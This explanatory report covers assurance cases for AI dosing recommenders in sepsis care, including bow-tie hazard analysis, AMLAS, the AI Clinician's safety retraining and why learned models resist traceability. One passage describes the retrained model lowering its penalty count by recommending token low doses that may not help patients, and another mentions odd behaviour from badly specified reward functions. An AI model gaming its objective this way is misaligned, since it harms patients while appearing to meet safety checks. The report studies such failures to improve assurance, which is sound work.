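# Assurance cases and verifiable evidence for AI-generated operational recommendations

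## Assurance cases and machine-generated recommendations

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers call it a safety case. Companies that run reactors, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, mostly about equipment whose designers could explain what each part was for. AI systems now suggest actions to people in similar workplaces. One system may propose a drug dose to an intensive care doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Another may propose that an air traffic controller clear an aircraft to climb, turn or land. These are operational recommendations, specific actions that a system proposes to a person who decides whether to carry them out. That person is called the operator, whether in a hospital ward or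 a control room. The safety case has to show that relying on the recommendations is acceptably safe where they are used, even though nobody wrote down the rules that produce them.

### Origins of the safety case

Britain's nuclear industry was the country's first to have safety cases, which Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Other industries worked under detailed rules that lawmakers had added in response to events since the Industrial Revolution. Stroud's *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026) describes how these laws fell behind new technology until the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set the goal of safe work and let employers decide how to achieve it. Employers who could not point to a rule had to give some other reason for believing that their work was safe, and the safety case grew out of that need.

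The use of safety cases spread after major accidents. In 1988 a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. After Lord Cullen's report on the disaster, offshore operators had to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks. Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, where he said that a safety case should make people think hard about how to reduce risks. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) repeats the remark to its inspectors in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its standards for military systems, and since the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 the people responsible for higher-risk residential buildings must keep what amounts to a safety case.

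Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases across industries and found that they are an accepted way to show that a system is acceptably safe. The review also reported criticism that poor safety cases had contributed to accidents by encouraging a tick-box attitude, and studies that found little evidence of the value of safety cases for regulatory oversight.

Machine learning, in which software acquires its behaviour from data, adds a reason to use assurance cases. The usual alternative is to follow functional safety standards, which give each safety function an integrity level according to the risk and list development measures that suit that level. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that these lists do not carry over to machine learning. The standards never state how effective a software measure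 has to be, so nobody can tell whether a new measure for machine learning is as good as the old one for ordinary code. The error rates also differ widely. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, whereas models for common classification tasks erred between once in ten and once in a thousand times. Models have improved since 2022, but the lack of a way to compare measures would be a problem at any error rate. Adler and Klaes would have the developer argue that the chosen measures are enough for the particular system.

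### How safe is safe enough

British law requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, not to eliminate it. Specialists call this standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Its meaning comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board, which the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, reproduces in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The court required the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a precaution must still be taken when they only somewhat outweigh its benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accordingly expects a safety case to document every option the company considered and explain why each rejected option was less effective or grossly disproportionate.

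Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for ONR, considers an AI system whose outputs are so tightly bounded that none could cause a hazard. A random number generator within the same bounds would be just as harmless. Being harmless therefore makes the risk tolerable but does not by itself make it ALARP, and the company must still show that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative.

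The wording of the test may change. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that ministers rather than individual regulators set the national standard for tolerable risk, and that safety cases again be written for the people who run the plant. In March 2026 the government said it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and appoint an expert panel to report by June, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late at the end of September.

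### The parts of an argument

*Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard published jointly by ISO, IEC and IEEE as 15026-2, defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that gives "a convincing and sound argument for a claim on the basis of tangible evidence" in a given context. "Sound" has its logical meaning here: the conclusion follows from the premises and every premise is true. This is hard to achieve because most evidence about a complex system is uncertain, so the usual solution is to include the uncertainty in the claim. For example, evidence can support the claim that a memory board fails less than once in a thousand years of use, but not that it never fails.

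The companion volume on vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), treats claims, and the argument and evidence that support them, as the essential concepts. A claim is a statement that the case must show to be true, either directly from evidence or through smaller sub-claims. ONR's example is the claim that reactor fuel remains an intact barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and anticipated faults. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Evidence consists of the facts the argument relies on, such as test results, calculations and operating records.

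ISO/IEC/IEEE asks for each item of evidence to be accompanied by a statement of where it applies, how uncertain it is and what it assumes. Stroud's slides illustrate why with two certificates for one car from the MOT, the annual British roadworthiness test. The older certificate is a pass with no remarks, but it had expired eleven days before his talk. The newer one is a pass with notes about a nail in a tyre and a cracked rear lamp. Each would give limited, temporary support to the claim that the car is roadworthy, but neither establishes it.

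Context and assumptions also frame the argument. Context defines the terms, such as which patients count as adults and what level of risk is tolerable, and specifies which documents apply. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it. Adler and Klaes describe a safety component that detects workers with an infrared camera. Its assurance case relies on the assumption that the camera can detect a worker's body heat through any clothing. That assumption may become a rule about work clothes.

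Put together, a very small argument about software that proposes doses of a blood-pressure drug might run like this:

- Claim: on this ward, the software never causes a patient to receive more than the pharmacists' maximum dose.
- Argument: a proposal can do harm of this kind only if it appears on the screen, and a separate check keeps any dose above the maximum off the screen.
- Evidence: the log of a test in which engineers fed the check thousands of doses on both sides of the maximum.
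- Assumption: the pharmacists have set the right maximum for each patient.

Writing out the argument soon reveals a gap, because a doctor could read a permitted dose correctly and then mistype it into the pump. The argument also omits the more common worry that a dose within the maximum is wrong for this patient.

Real cases contain hundreds of claims, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, shows claims as "goals", the reasoning that divides them as "strategies" and the evidence as "solutions", with context and assumptions at the side. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the notation that Adelard uses, has a type of node for each of the three parts in its name. Stroud lists five standard moves for building a CAE argument: split a claim into parts, replace it with a claim about something equivalent,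 make a vague term precise, calculate a value, or attach evidence. The 15026 standard requires neither notation and includes a comparison of their terms with its own. ONR also leaves the format to the company, but warns that adoption programmes led by software tools have been unproductive and that a detailed diagram can give an illusion of rigour if nobody challenges its content.

### Information, advice and control

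How much a case must prove depends on what the AI is allowed to do. Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies facts or insight; the operator draws the conclusions | Retrieving plant documents in answer to a question |
| Advice | Suggests an action or a reading of the data; the operator must accept an action before it happens | Marking a person on a security camera feed |
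| Limited control | Takes simple actions within preset bounds; the operator can step in or veto | Setting the flow rate through a pipe |
| Full autonomy | Plans sequences of actions across several linked systems, with little oversight | A vehicle that plans its own route |

Operational recommendations belong to the advice level, which also includes highlighted anomalies and AI that helps engineers with a design. The levels can overlap in one product. Sepsis software gives information when it charts a patient's blood pressure and advice when it proposes a dose. If the hospital connected the software to the drug pump and let it adjust the flow within a set range, it would have limited control. Habit can have a similar effect, because a doctor who accepts every dose without checking it has handed over the decision, whatever the system's label. Adelard recommends that developers of assurance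 methods work on the levels up to limited control before they attempt full autonomy.

Software's advice is harder to check than the information it reports. If the software reports a patient's latest blood lactate, a sign of how well oxygen is reaching the tissues, a nurse who doubts the figure can check the laboratory record. If it proposes raising the blood-pressure drug by a third, no record holds the right answer. The doctor can only form a separate judgement, and if the two disagree, the disagreement does not show which is wrong. The people testing the software cannot list all the advice it might give for every patient at every moment, and they usually cannot find out why it gave a particular piece. Adelard concludes that it is far more important at the level of advice that operators give the output the weight it deserves.

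Information can be hard to check. A summary of a patient's notes may be accurate in every sentence but omit an important allergy, and a missing fact is harder to spot than a false one. Adelard also points out that employers may buy AI to handle more work or to use less skilled, cheaper operators. This would leave operators with less time or knowledge to catch mistakes, even when the safety case relies on them to do so.

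### How a model comes by its advice

In this field, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to fit data. In supervised learning, each training example includes the expected output. A dosing model might be trained on the records of thousands of past patients, including the dose a doctor gave each one, and it would learn to recommend roughly what those doctors gave. Testers can then compare its output with the recorded dose for patients who were not in the training data, although the doctor's choice may not have been the best one.

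Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of an expected output. The designers write a reward function, for example one that gives points when a patient is alive three months later, and the algorithm searches for the choices that earn the most points. It can arrive at treatments that no doctor in the data would have picked, which is its appeal but also leaves testers without a recorded answer to compare against. The results depend heavily on whether the reward function matches what the designers intended, and Adelard notes the many stories of odd behaviour from systems whose reward functions were badly specified. Products often combine methods. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, typically learns first from unlabelled text and then through supervised and reinforcement learning.

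Most proposals for hazardous settings involve a frozen model, whose training ends before anyone uses the system. If the model kept learning in service, its developer would have to show that every change it might make to itself is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases. Freezing a model makes it stable enough to test, because the version tested is the version in use. But engineers still cannot trace its outputs back to design decisions, and a retrained version needs new tests.

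### What the case has to answer

A safety case for an advisory system starts with what could go wrong. For a sepsis recommender, the hazards include a harmful dose, a dose given too late, a recommendation based on another patient's blood test, and a display failure at a critical moment. The case must specify what would prevent each fault from harming the patient. Adelard identifies three broad lines of argument: the surrounding system can tolerate the AI's failures, something else prevents them from causing harm, or the AI removes more serious risks than it adds.

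The next question is how well the recommendations perform in the conditions where people will rely on them, and compared with what. An average over all patients can hide poor advice for unusual patients, who may be the ones the doctor most wants help with.

The case must also include evidence on whether the operator would notice a bad recommendation in time to reject it. Giving a person the final decision proves little by itself, because operators can trust a system too much after a run of good advice or start ignoring it after a few early mistakes.

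Finally, someone has to be able to check afterwards what happened. If a patient deteriorates after a doctor accepts a proposed dose, investigators will want to know which version of the model was running, what data it received, what it displayed and what the doctor did next. If the hospital has kept only the final prescription, they can learn at most what the doctor did.

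## Tracing harm from its causes to its consequences

To find out what could go wrong with an advisory system, safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards. For example, a patient might have a stroke because her blood pressure rose sharply after a nurse gave her too much of a drug, and the nurse gave that dose because a doctor had accepted a bad recommendation. Engineers write down such chains before any harm occurs, along with anything that could interrupt them, to produce a trace that links causes, hazards and harm. They made traces for pumps and valves long before machine learning, and much of the method still works because a model that proposes drug doses depends on ordinary things such as laboratory results, screens and infusion pumps.

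Researchers have built partial traces for two sepsis recommenders. Both propose doses of intravenous fluids, which fill the blood vessels, and vasopressors, which narrow the vessels to raise blood pressure. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, and too much can cause bleeding, strokes or a dangerous build-up of fluid. Doctors have no agreed standard for the right dose.

### From the workflow to the causes

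Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, began by drawing the workflow around a model that other researchers had published. Staff screen the patient for sepsis, and a doctor chooses initial doses. The doctor then sees the model's recommendation and makes a final decision, which a nurse carries out. Most advisory systems in healthcare show their recommendation first, but Jia and colleagues reversed the order so that a later trial could measure how often the model changes a doctor's mind. They would drop the doctor's initial choice once there was enough trust in the model, and a safety case that relied on that step would then need revising.

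The drawing also shows details that a description of the software would miss. Nurses usually adjust the drug at the bedside, following general instructions from the doctor, so the dose a patient receives may differ from the one the doctor saw on the screen.

The next step is to name the hazards. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers did this with a method called SHARD, which adapts a technique from the chemical industry. Chemical engineers ask what would happen if a flow through a pipe stopped, reversed or came too late. SHARD applies similar prompts to the flow of information: omission, commission (doing something that nobody intended), early, late and incorrect. For vasopressors the team arrived at six hazards:

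- no drug
- an unnecessary drug
- the wrong drug
- the wrong dose
- a sudden change between two consecutive doses
- a delay

The list omits "early" because researchers were still studying whether earlier vasopressors help. It therefore reflects medical opinion in 2021 and would need revisiting if that research settled the question.

The team then worked back through the workflow from each hazard, checking at every activity whether the fault could start there or carry over from an earlier one. For a sudden change of dose, they found 19 possible causes. Six occur when the nurse gives the drug, such as a kink in the line or a miscalculated dose. Three involve the doctor's decision, including when the model recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it through automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily. Five concern the model's development: its input features, reward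 function, cost function (the quantity that training tries to minimise), training settings and data. The remaining five are faults in the data the model receives in use, such as another patient's test results.

A sharp drop in a vasopressor dose can cause very low blood pressure, kidney failure or a heart attack, while a sharp rise can cause very high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Either can cause a stroke. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so staff have little time to notice a mistake before it takes effect.

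### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers often draw these causes and consequences as a bow-tie. A single event, called the "top event", sits at the knot. Lines connect it to its causes, called "threats", on the left and to its consequences on the right. The "hazard" is the dangerous thing or activity behind the top event, such as the use of a powerful drug on a sepsis ward. Barriers on the left-hand lines stop a threat from leading to the event, and those on the right-hand lines limit the damage after it. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025), from a European project on digital assistants for aviation, adds "escalation factors", the reasons a barrier might fail.

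For an advisory system, a useful top event is that the operator acts on a harmful recommendation. A bad recommendation that the doctor rejects does the patient no direct harm. "Acts on" has to include following advice to do nothing, since withholding a drug can kill. The left side of such a bow-tie for a sepsis ward might include these lines:

| Threat | Barrier | What could defeat the barrier |
|---|---|---|
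| The software receives another patient's blood test | It compares the identity number on each result with the patient's | A clerk typed the wrong number |
| The model recommends too high a dose | The doctor chooses a dose first and compares the two | The doctor is busy and copies the screen |
| The screen shows an old recommendation | The software removes recommendations after a set time | One of the clocks is wrong |

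On the right of the diagram, a nurse might question the order, an alarm might sound when the patient's pressure changes, and staff might reduce the dose in time. A separate diagram would need to cover a doctor who rejects good advice or waits for advice that never arrives.

Jia and colleagues drew two linked bow-tie diagrams. In the first, the top event is that the model recommends a sharp change in dose, and the threats are the five development faults. That event is a threat in the second diagram, where the top event is that the patient receives the sudden change. The doctor's acceptance of the recommendation links the two diagrams. This layout makes the model's place in the chain easy to find, and a reader can check the threats against the list of 19 causes to see whether any are missing.

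Whether a bow-tie suits AI at all is disputed. In September 2024 the UK Civil Aviation Authority hosted a two-day workshop at which 21 SafeTeam members tried the method on their own projects. They found it good at showing cause and effect, but poor at representing learning systems and the interaction between people and machines. They concluded that it was not appropriate for higher levels of automation. The authority has not adopted this conclusion as a formal position.

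The point about interaction still applies to an advisory system, despite its low level of automation. A bow-tie shows the doctor and the model as separate, but the doctor could become a weaker barrier as the model improves, because a run of good advice can make doctors less watchful. An engineer can note this as an escalation factor, but the diagram cannot show that the model's performance and the doctor's vigilance change together.

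The SafeTeam Consortium lists several alternatives. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identifies control actions that become unsafe in some circumstances, even when no part has failed. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from how work normally goes well and examines how small variations could combine. For example, a controller might accept clearances a little faster on busy days while the software's traffic data arrives a little later. Either variation would be harmless alone. Regulators do not usually prescribe a method, so a team could use one of these to find hazards and a bow-tie to present them.

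### From hazards to requirements on the model

Machine-learning engineers need hazards translated into safety requirements, which are testable conditions on the model that make a hazard less likely. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a way to derive these requirements. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the written argument, and after a failure in one stage the team may have to return to another.

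The first two stages link the hazard to the model. The team starts with what the whole system must do to be safe and decides how much of that the machine-learning component is responsible for. The component's requirement may be less strict if there are other safeguards, such as a clinician who independently checks the output, provided the team has allowed for automation bias. The team then turns the requirement into something it can measure. In one AMLAS example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must recognise pedestrians there in their correct position. The model must therefore draw boxes around pedestrians that are no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.

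This translation can lose some of the meaning. A model might meet the 10% requirement on every pedestrian it detects and still miss one, which is why AMLAS also calls for requirements on detection. Errors also differ in severity. Mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 70 mph sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign, but both errors lower a simple accuracy score equally.

The main requirement Jia and colleagues derived for their sepsis model was that "sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice". Five supporting requirements correspond to the five causes in the model's development. These include requirements that the input features contain enough information to control sudden changes and that the cost function penalise hazardous behaviour. Comparing the model with existing practice is consistent with AMLAS, which allows a team to base its criterion for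 acceptable risk on the system it already has. But the main requirement set no numerical limit for "close to", which caused problems when the team tested the model.

AMLAS is limited for sepsis because it takes the requirements on the whole system as given. Hawkins and colleagues ask the team to record the correctness of those requirements as an assumption, which the hospital's wider safety case must justify. If the clinical team has missed a hazard, a model can pass through all six stages without anyone testing for it.

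The other limit is that AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, whereas both sepsis models use reinforcement learning. Hawkins and colleagues thought that their guidance on requirements and data might also help with reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) argues that AMLAS does not directly apply to the particular problems of reinforcement learning, and presents an adapted version, AMLAS-RL, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision. A collision is easy to recognise, but for sepsis the engineers first have to decide what counts as a comparable failure.

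### The AI Clinician

A team at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018. It learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. *Rewards and reprimands* (University of York, 2022), an account by two of the Imperial researchers, explains that Yan Jia of York identified a hazard in this design because no hard-coded rule prevented the model from recommending something obviously dangerous.

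Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used AMLAS to address this. They could not say what the best dose was, so they defined four situations in which a dose was probably far too low or far too high. The definitions use two pressures, both in millimetres of mercury: mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries, and central venous pressure (CVP), which is measured in the large veins near the heart and is a rough guide to whether the patient has enough fluid. The team checked 984,269 decision points in the records against these definitions.

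| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluids at 20 mL an hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | The maximum dose, over 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Fluids withheld | MAP 55 or below, CVP 5 or below | No fluids | 661 | 356 (54%) |
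| Too much fluid | MAP 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The maximum rate, over 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

At each decision point, the team compared the dose the clinician gave with the dose the model would have recommended. Because doctors do not agree on where low or high blood pressure begins, the team repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than the clinicians in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth and rarest, withheld fluids, the difference was not statistically significant.

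The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward each time a clinician in the training records had made one of the unsafe decisions, and trained the model again. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. The training method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward of each possible dose for a patient in a given condition, and the model recommends the dose with the highest estimate. The penalty lowers the estimate for an unsafe dose but does not rule the dose out, so the model will still recommend it if its estimate is still the highest after training on the records.

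The clinicians made unsafe decisions at 21,489 points, or 2.2% of the total. The original model made unsafe recommendations at 20,079 points and the retrained model at 18,929, or 1.9%. The retrained model's total is 12% lower than the clinicians' but only 5.7% lower than the original model's, so more than half of its improvement over the clinicians came before the team's safety work. An estimate from the old records suggested that the penalty only slightly reduced the expected benefit to patients.

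### What the counts establish

The 12% reduction is progress on the team's own measure, but the retrained model still gave hazardous advice about once in every 52 decision points. A hard limit in the software would have blocked all of it, as long as the blood pressure readings were correct. It would also have addressed the hazard Jia identified, the absence of fixed rules, which the penalty leaves in place. But some patients need unusual treatment. Festor and colleagues mention people with bleeding around the brain and narrowed blood vessels, whose doctors may raise their blood pressure on purpose. Doctors would need some way to override a limit.

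The model can also avoid the penalty without recommending good treatment. A patient with very low pressure no longer counts as untreated if the model recommends even the smallest dose of vasopressor. After retraining, the model recommended low doses more often, which Festor and colleagues interpret as a possible attempt to correct untreated low pressure. They may be right, but the count does not measure whether the small doses were large enough to help. Similarly, a vasopressor dose just below the maximum passes the test even if the patient's pressure is already high.

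The comparison with clinicians is weaker still. Untreated low pressure accounts for roughly seven in ten of their unsafe decisions, and in many of those cases the doctor may have had a good reason. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to leave low pressure untreated in patients who had less organ failure, had low lactate and were not sedated. They suggest that doctors may have tolerated it because these patients were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably also at the end of life, although the team tried to exclude them. The records contain the dose but not the reason for it, so the rules count a sensible decision as a mistake, and the retraining penalised the model for learning from it. The York account calls the scenarios "unquestionably dangerous", which is stronger than the published results support.

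The four scenarios also overlap, so the clinicians' counts in the table should not be added together. For example, a doctor who gives neither fluids nor vasopressors to a patient with very low arterial and venous pressure breaks two rules with one decision. The counts sum to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Overlap would make the sum exceed the total, but such a round difference could also be an arithmetic error.

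The people who wrote the rules included the model's builders. They had the right expertise and refined the scenarios over several rounds, but they could only choose hazards that the database recorded. They name other hazards that a finished system would have to cover, such as giving rapid fluids to someone with heart failure. A safety case would need clinicians from outside the project to look for more.

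The totals also come from the training data, so they do not show how the retrained model would do with new patients. The statistical test treats every decision as independent, although one patient contributes many similar decisions, so the differences are less certain than the test result implies. More importantly, nobody carried out the model's recommendations, and each one was a response to a patient whose condition depended on the doctors' earlier decisions. If the model had guided treatment from the beginning, dangerously low pressure might have become rarer or more common, and we cannot tell which from these records.

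### Trials since 2022

Festor and colleagues described the 2018 version as a proof of concept, not meant for use as it stood, and their 2022 work left out two parts of AMLAS, data management and deployment testing. Imperial College London planned two studies that would supply some of the missing evidence. The protocol for the first, XP1, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, describes an observational study in four intensive care units that aimed to confirm that the software was robust and reliable. The team ran the system in "shadow mode", showing batches of patient data to off-duty doctors so that its recommendations could not affect anyone's treatment.

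The second study, XP2, would put the system on computers at the bedsides of real patients in four units to test whether live use was feasible before a large randomised trial. It would have 64 planned participants, including both doctors and patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the public registry entry, lists the study as not yet enrolling. Another copy, AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, gives its status as unknown and its last update as 28 February 2023, which was also the planned start date. Until Imperial publishes results from live use, a safety case for the AI Clinician would have to rely on tests with old records and a simulation in which 40 doctors responded to an AI system's advice.

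In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained reinforcement learning models on existing records. Of these, 45 relied entirely on past data, and only three had tested their models in a prospective trial with people.

### Sudden changes of dose

The AI Clinician's four scenarios treat each dose separately, so they cannot detect a dangerous jump from one dose to the next. Jia and colleagues tested their own model for such jumps, using the records of 2,160 patients held out of the training data. They counted a change as sudden if the vasopressor dose rose or fell by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step. Under their doctors' care, 3% of the patients had a sudden change, compared with 35% who would have had one under the model's recommendations.

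The team then made two alterations. They gave the model an extra input, the change in dose relative to the previous one, so that it had information about the jump as well as the patient's current condition. They also added a term to the cost function:

λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Here V is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows with the size of the change beyond that. The new model recommended sudden changes for 8% of the patients, a reduction of more than three-quarters.

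Jia and colleagues concluded that the model now met the requirement to be close to clinician practice, but its 8% rate is almost three times the clinicians' rate. The model would have failed a requirement with a specific limit, such as no more than one percentage point above the clinicians. The 0.75 threshold is also very narrow. The model chooses among five levels of vasopressor, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, and only a jump between zero and the highest level exceeds the threshold. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is nearly as large, at 0.746, but passes the test and incurs no penalty.

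This work ends with a written safety case, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment "is controlled", since nobody could claim to have eliminated it. The argument has one branch for each treatment. The fluids branch and the claims about other vasopressor hazards are undeveloped. For the hazard of sudden changes, the case claims that the barriers are diverse and effective, and divides this into six claims. Two concern the clinicians and the infusion pump, and four concern the model's evaluation, design, data and interpretability, meaning how well people can understand the basis of its recommendations.

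The evidence that Jia and colleagues describe concerns the four claims about the model, and most of it comes from work finished before the system reaches a ward. Testing and good design make a harmful recommendation less likely, but they cannot stop one that has already appeared on the screen. The pump's alarm deals with faults such as a kinked line, so only the doctor, and a nurse who may question the order, stand between a sudden change recommended by the model and the patient. The argument depends heavily on the doctor and nurse but includes the least evidence about them.

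### Where the trace stops

An engineer with this trace can follow a patient's stroke back through the nurse, the doctor and the screen to the model's recommendation, or follow a wrong laboratory result forward until it enters the model. The engineer can name a hazard, write a requirement and run a test for each of these steps. For the step from the model's input to its output, however, the trace only lists things that might have gone wrong during development.

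That list can miss things. Most researchers group medical records into fixed time intervals before training a model, and four hours is standard in sepsis work. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 10:20 and a doctor raises the insulin at 10:40. Data preparation commonly pairs each treatment with the measurements from the previous interval, so the 10:20 reading seems to come after the insulin, as if the drug had caused it. Frost and colleagues found that grouping reversed the apparent order in over 70% of the paired measurements and insulin adjustments that fell within the same interval. They did not measure the effect on vasopressors, but these also act quickly and doctors adjust them in response to frequent readings. Jia and colleagues did list unsuitable training data as a cause, but their requirement for it only covers which patients to include, so a dataset could meet it with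 many causes and effects reversed.

Even a complete list would not explain the model's behaviour. Jia and colleagues judged that the original model satisfied all five supporting requirements and should therefore satisfy the main one, but when they tested it, they found the sudden changes in 35% of patients. In conventional software, an engineer could have looked for the lines of code that produced the jumps. Here the team could only choose likely causes from the list, change the input features and the cost function together, and retrain the model. The rate fell to 8%, but the result does not show how much each change contributed, or why the remaining 170 patients would still have had a sudden change.

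## Why a learned model's behaviour cannot be traced to its design

The team that retrained the sepsis model could not look for a faulty line of code, because nobody had written the part of the program that chose the doses. In conventional software, people write every part and can record why. Suppose a hospital wants its software never to show a vasopressor dose above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A designer specifies a check between the calculation and the screen, a programmer writes it to withhold any dose above 0.65, and a tester tries 0.64, 0.65 and 0.66. If the screen shows 0.70, an engineer can work back from the display to the code, the design and the requirement, and find which one is wrong.

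DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, requires traceability in both directions. Every requirement must lead to code that fulfils it and a test that confirms it, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. A reviewer who finds a routine with no corresponding requirement can then ask what it is for.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps, from describing the environment, through hazards and requirements, to the assurance case. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the software against its requirements, and they attribute the failures that did occur to an earlier step, validating the requirements. The Boeing 737 crashes, for example, involved a sensor fault whose dangers the developers had not dealt with. Learned components make two later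 steps difficult, specifying how the system will work and verifying it. Machine learning therefore weakens a part of the process that had worked very well, without making the requirements easier to get right.

### Examples in place of a specification

Conventional assurance assumes that somebody can state the correct behaviour for every input. Adelard points out that companies use AI mainly for tasks where nobody can. If doctors could state the right dose for every patient, a programmer could write it as ordinary code and the hospital would not need a model. Because they cannot, developers set a broad aim, such as recommending a suitable dose, and collect training examples, which in practice become the specification.

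A specification of this kind includes whatever is in the records. A model trained to copy the doctors in the AI Clinician's data would learn to leave some low blood pressure untreated, without learning why the doctors did so. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) starts from the premise that training data cannot fully capture what a system should do, and notes that many different models can predict equally well from the same data. A written specification can have gaps too, but people can read it and argue about what is missing, which they cannot do with a million dosing decisions.

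### Faulty inputs and corrected data

If a blood pressure sensor reads five points too high, an engineer working on conventional software can search for every line that uses the reading and calculate the effect. A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, multiplies the reading by learned numbers, mixes it with the other inputs and repeats this through many layers. The same five points might raise the recommended dose for one patient and lower it for another. Adelard considers it infeasible to trace an input fault to its effect on the output. An engineer can still run the model with and without the fault and compare the results, but the comparison covers only the patients tested.

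Corrections are just as hard to contain. Imagine a very simple model that learns the dose from mean arterial pressure by fitting a straight line to three past patients. Their pressures were 50, 60 and 70, and their doses 0.40, 0.20 and 0. The line

dose = 0.02 × (70 − pressure)

passes through all three points. Doctors then review the records and decide that the third patient should have received 0.12. The team corrects the record and fits the line again, using the standard method of making the squared errors as small as possible.

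| Pressure | Correct dose | Model before the correction | Model after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 70 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.10 |

The correction made the dose at 70 nearly right but made two doses wrong that had been exactly right. A programmer working with written rules would have changed only the dose at 70. This is not possible in the model because all three doses depend on the same two learned numbers, the slope and height of the line. Larger models also use the same numbers for different patients, and Adelard judges that nobody can predict the effect of a change to any but the simplest models. Even training on the same examples in a different order can produce a noticeably different model.

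### The points between tests

A more flexible model could match all three corrected records, but its flexibility makes testing harder. Go back to the original records, and suppose that doctors want the doses between them to follow the straight line. A second model adds a term to that line:

dose = 0.02 × (70 − P) + 0.5 × [max(P − 61, 0) − 2 × max(P − 62, 0) + max(P − 63, 0)]

P is the pressure. Each "max" piece is zero up to a certain pressure and then rises steadily. Many neural networks consist largely of pieces like these. Here the three pieces cancel out except between 61 and 63, where they form a peak.

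| Pressure | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Line with the added term | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Both models fit the three original records perfectly, and both pass tests at 60, 61, 63 and 64. At 62, the second model recommends about four times the intended dose, which is above the hospital's maximum.

Testers of conventional software cannot try every input either, so they concentrate on boundary values, such as 0.64 and 0.66 for the dose check. Adelard explains that this works only if testers know where the boundaries are and can predict what happens between them. Both conditions hold for the dose check, because the same line of code handles 0.30, 0.40 and 0.64. Testers of learned models often cannot rely on either condition, and defects have turned up far from any expected boundary.

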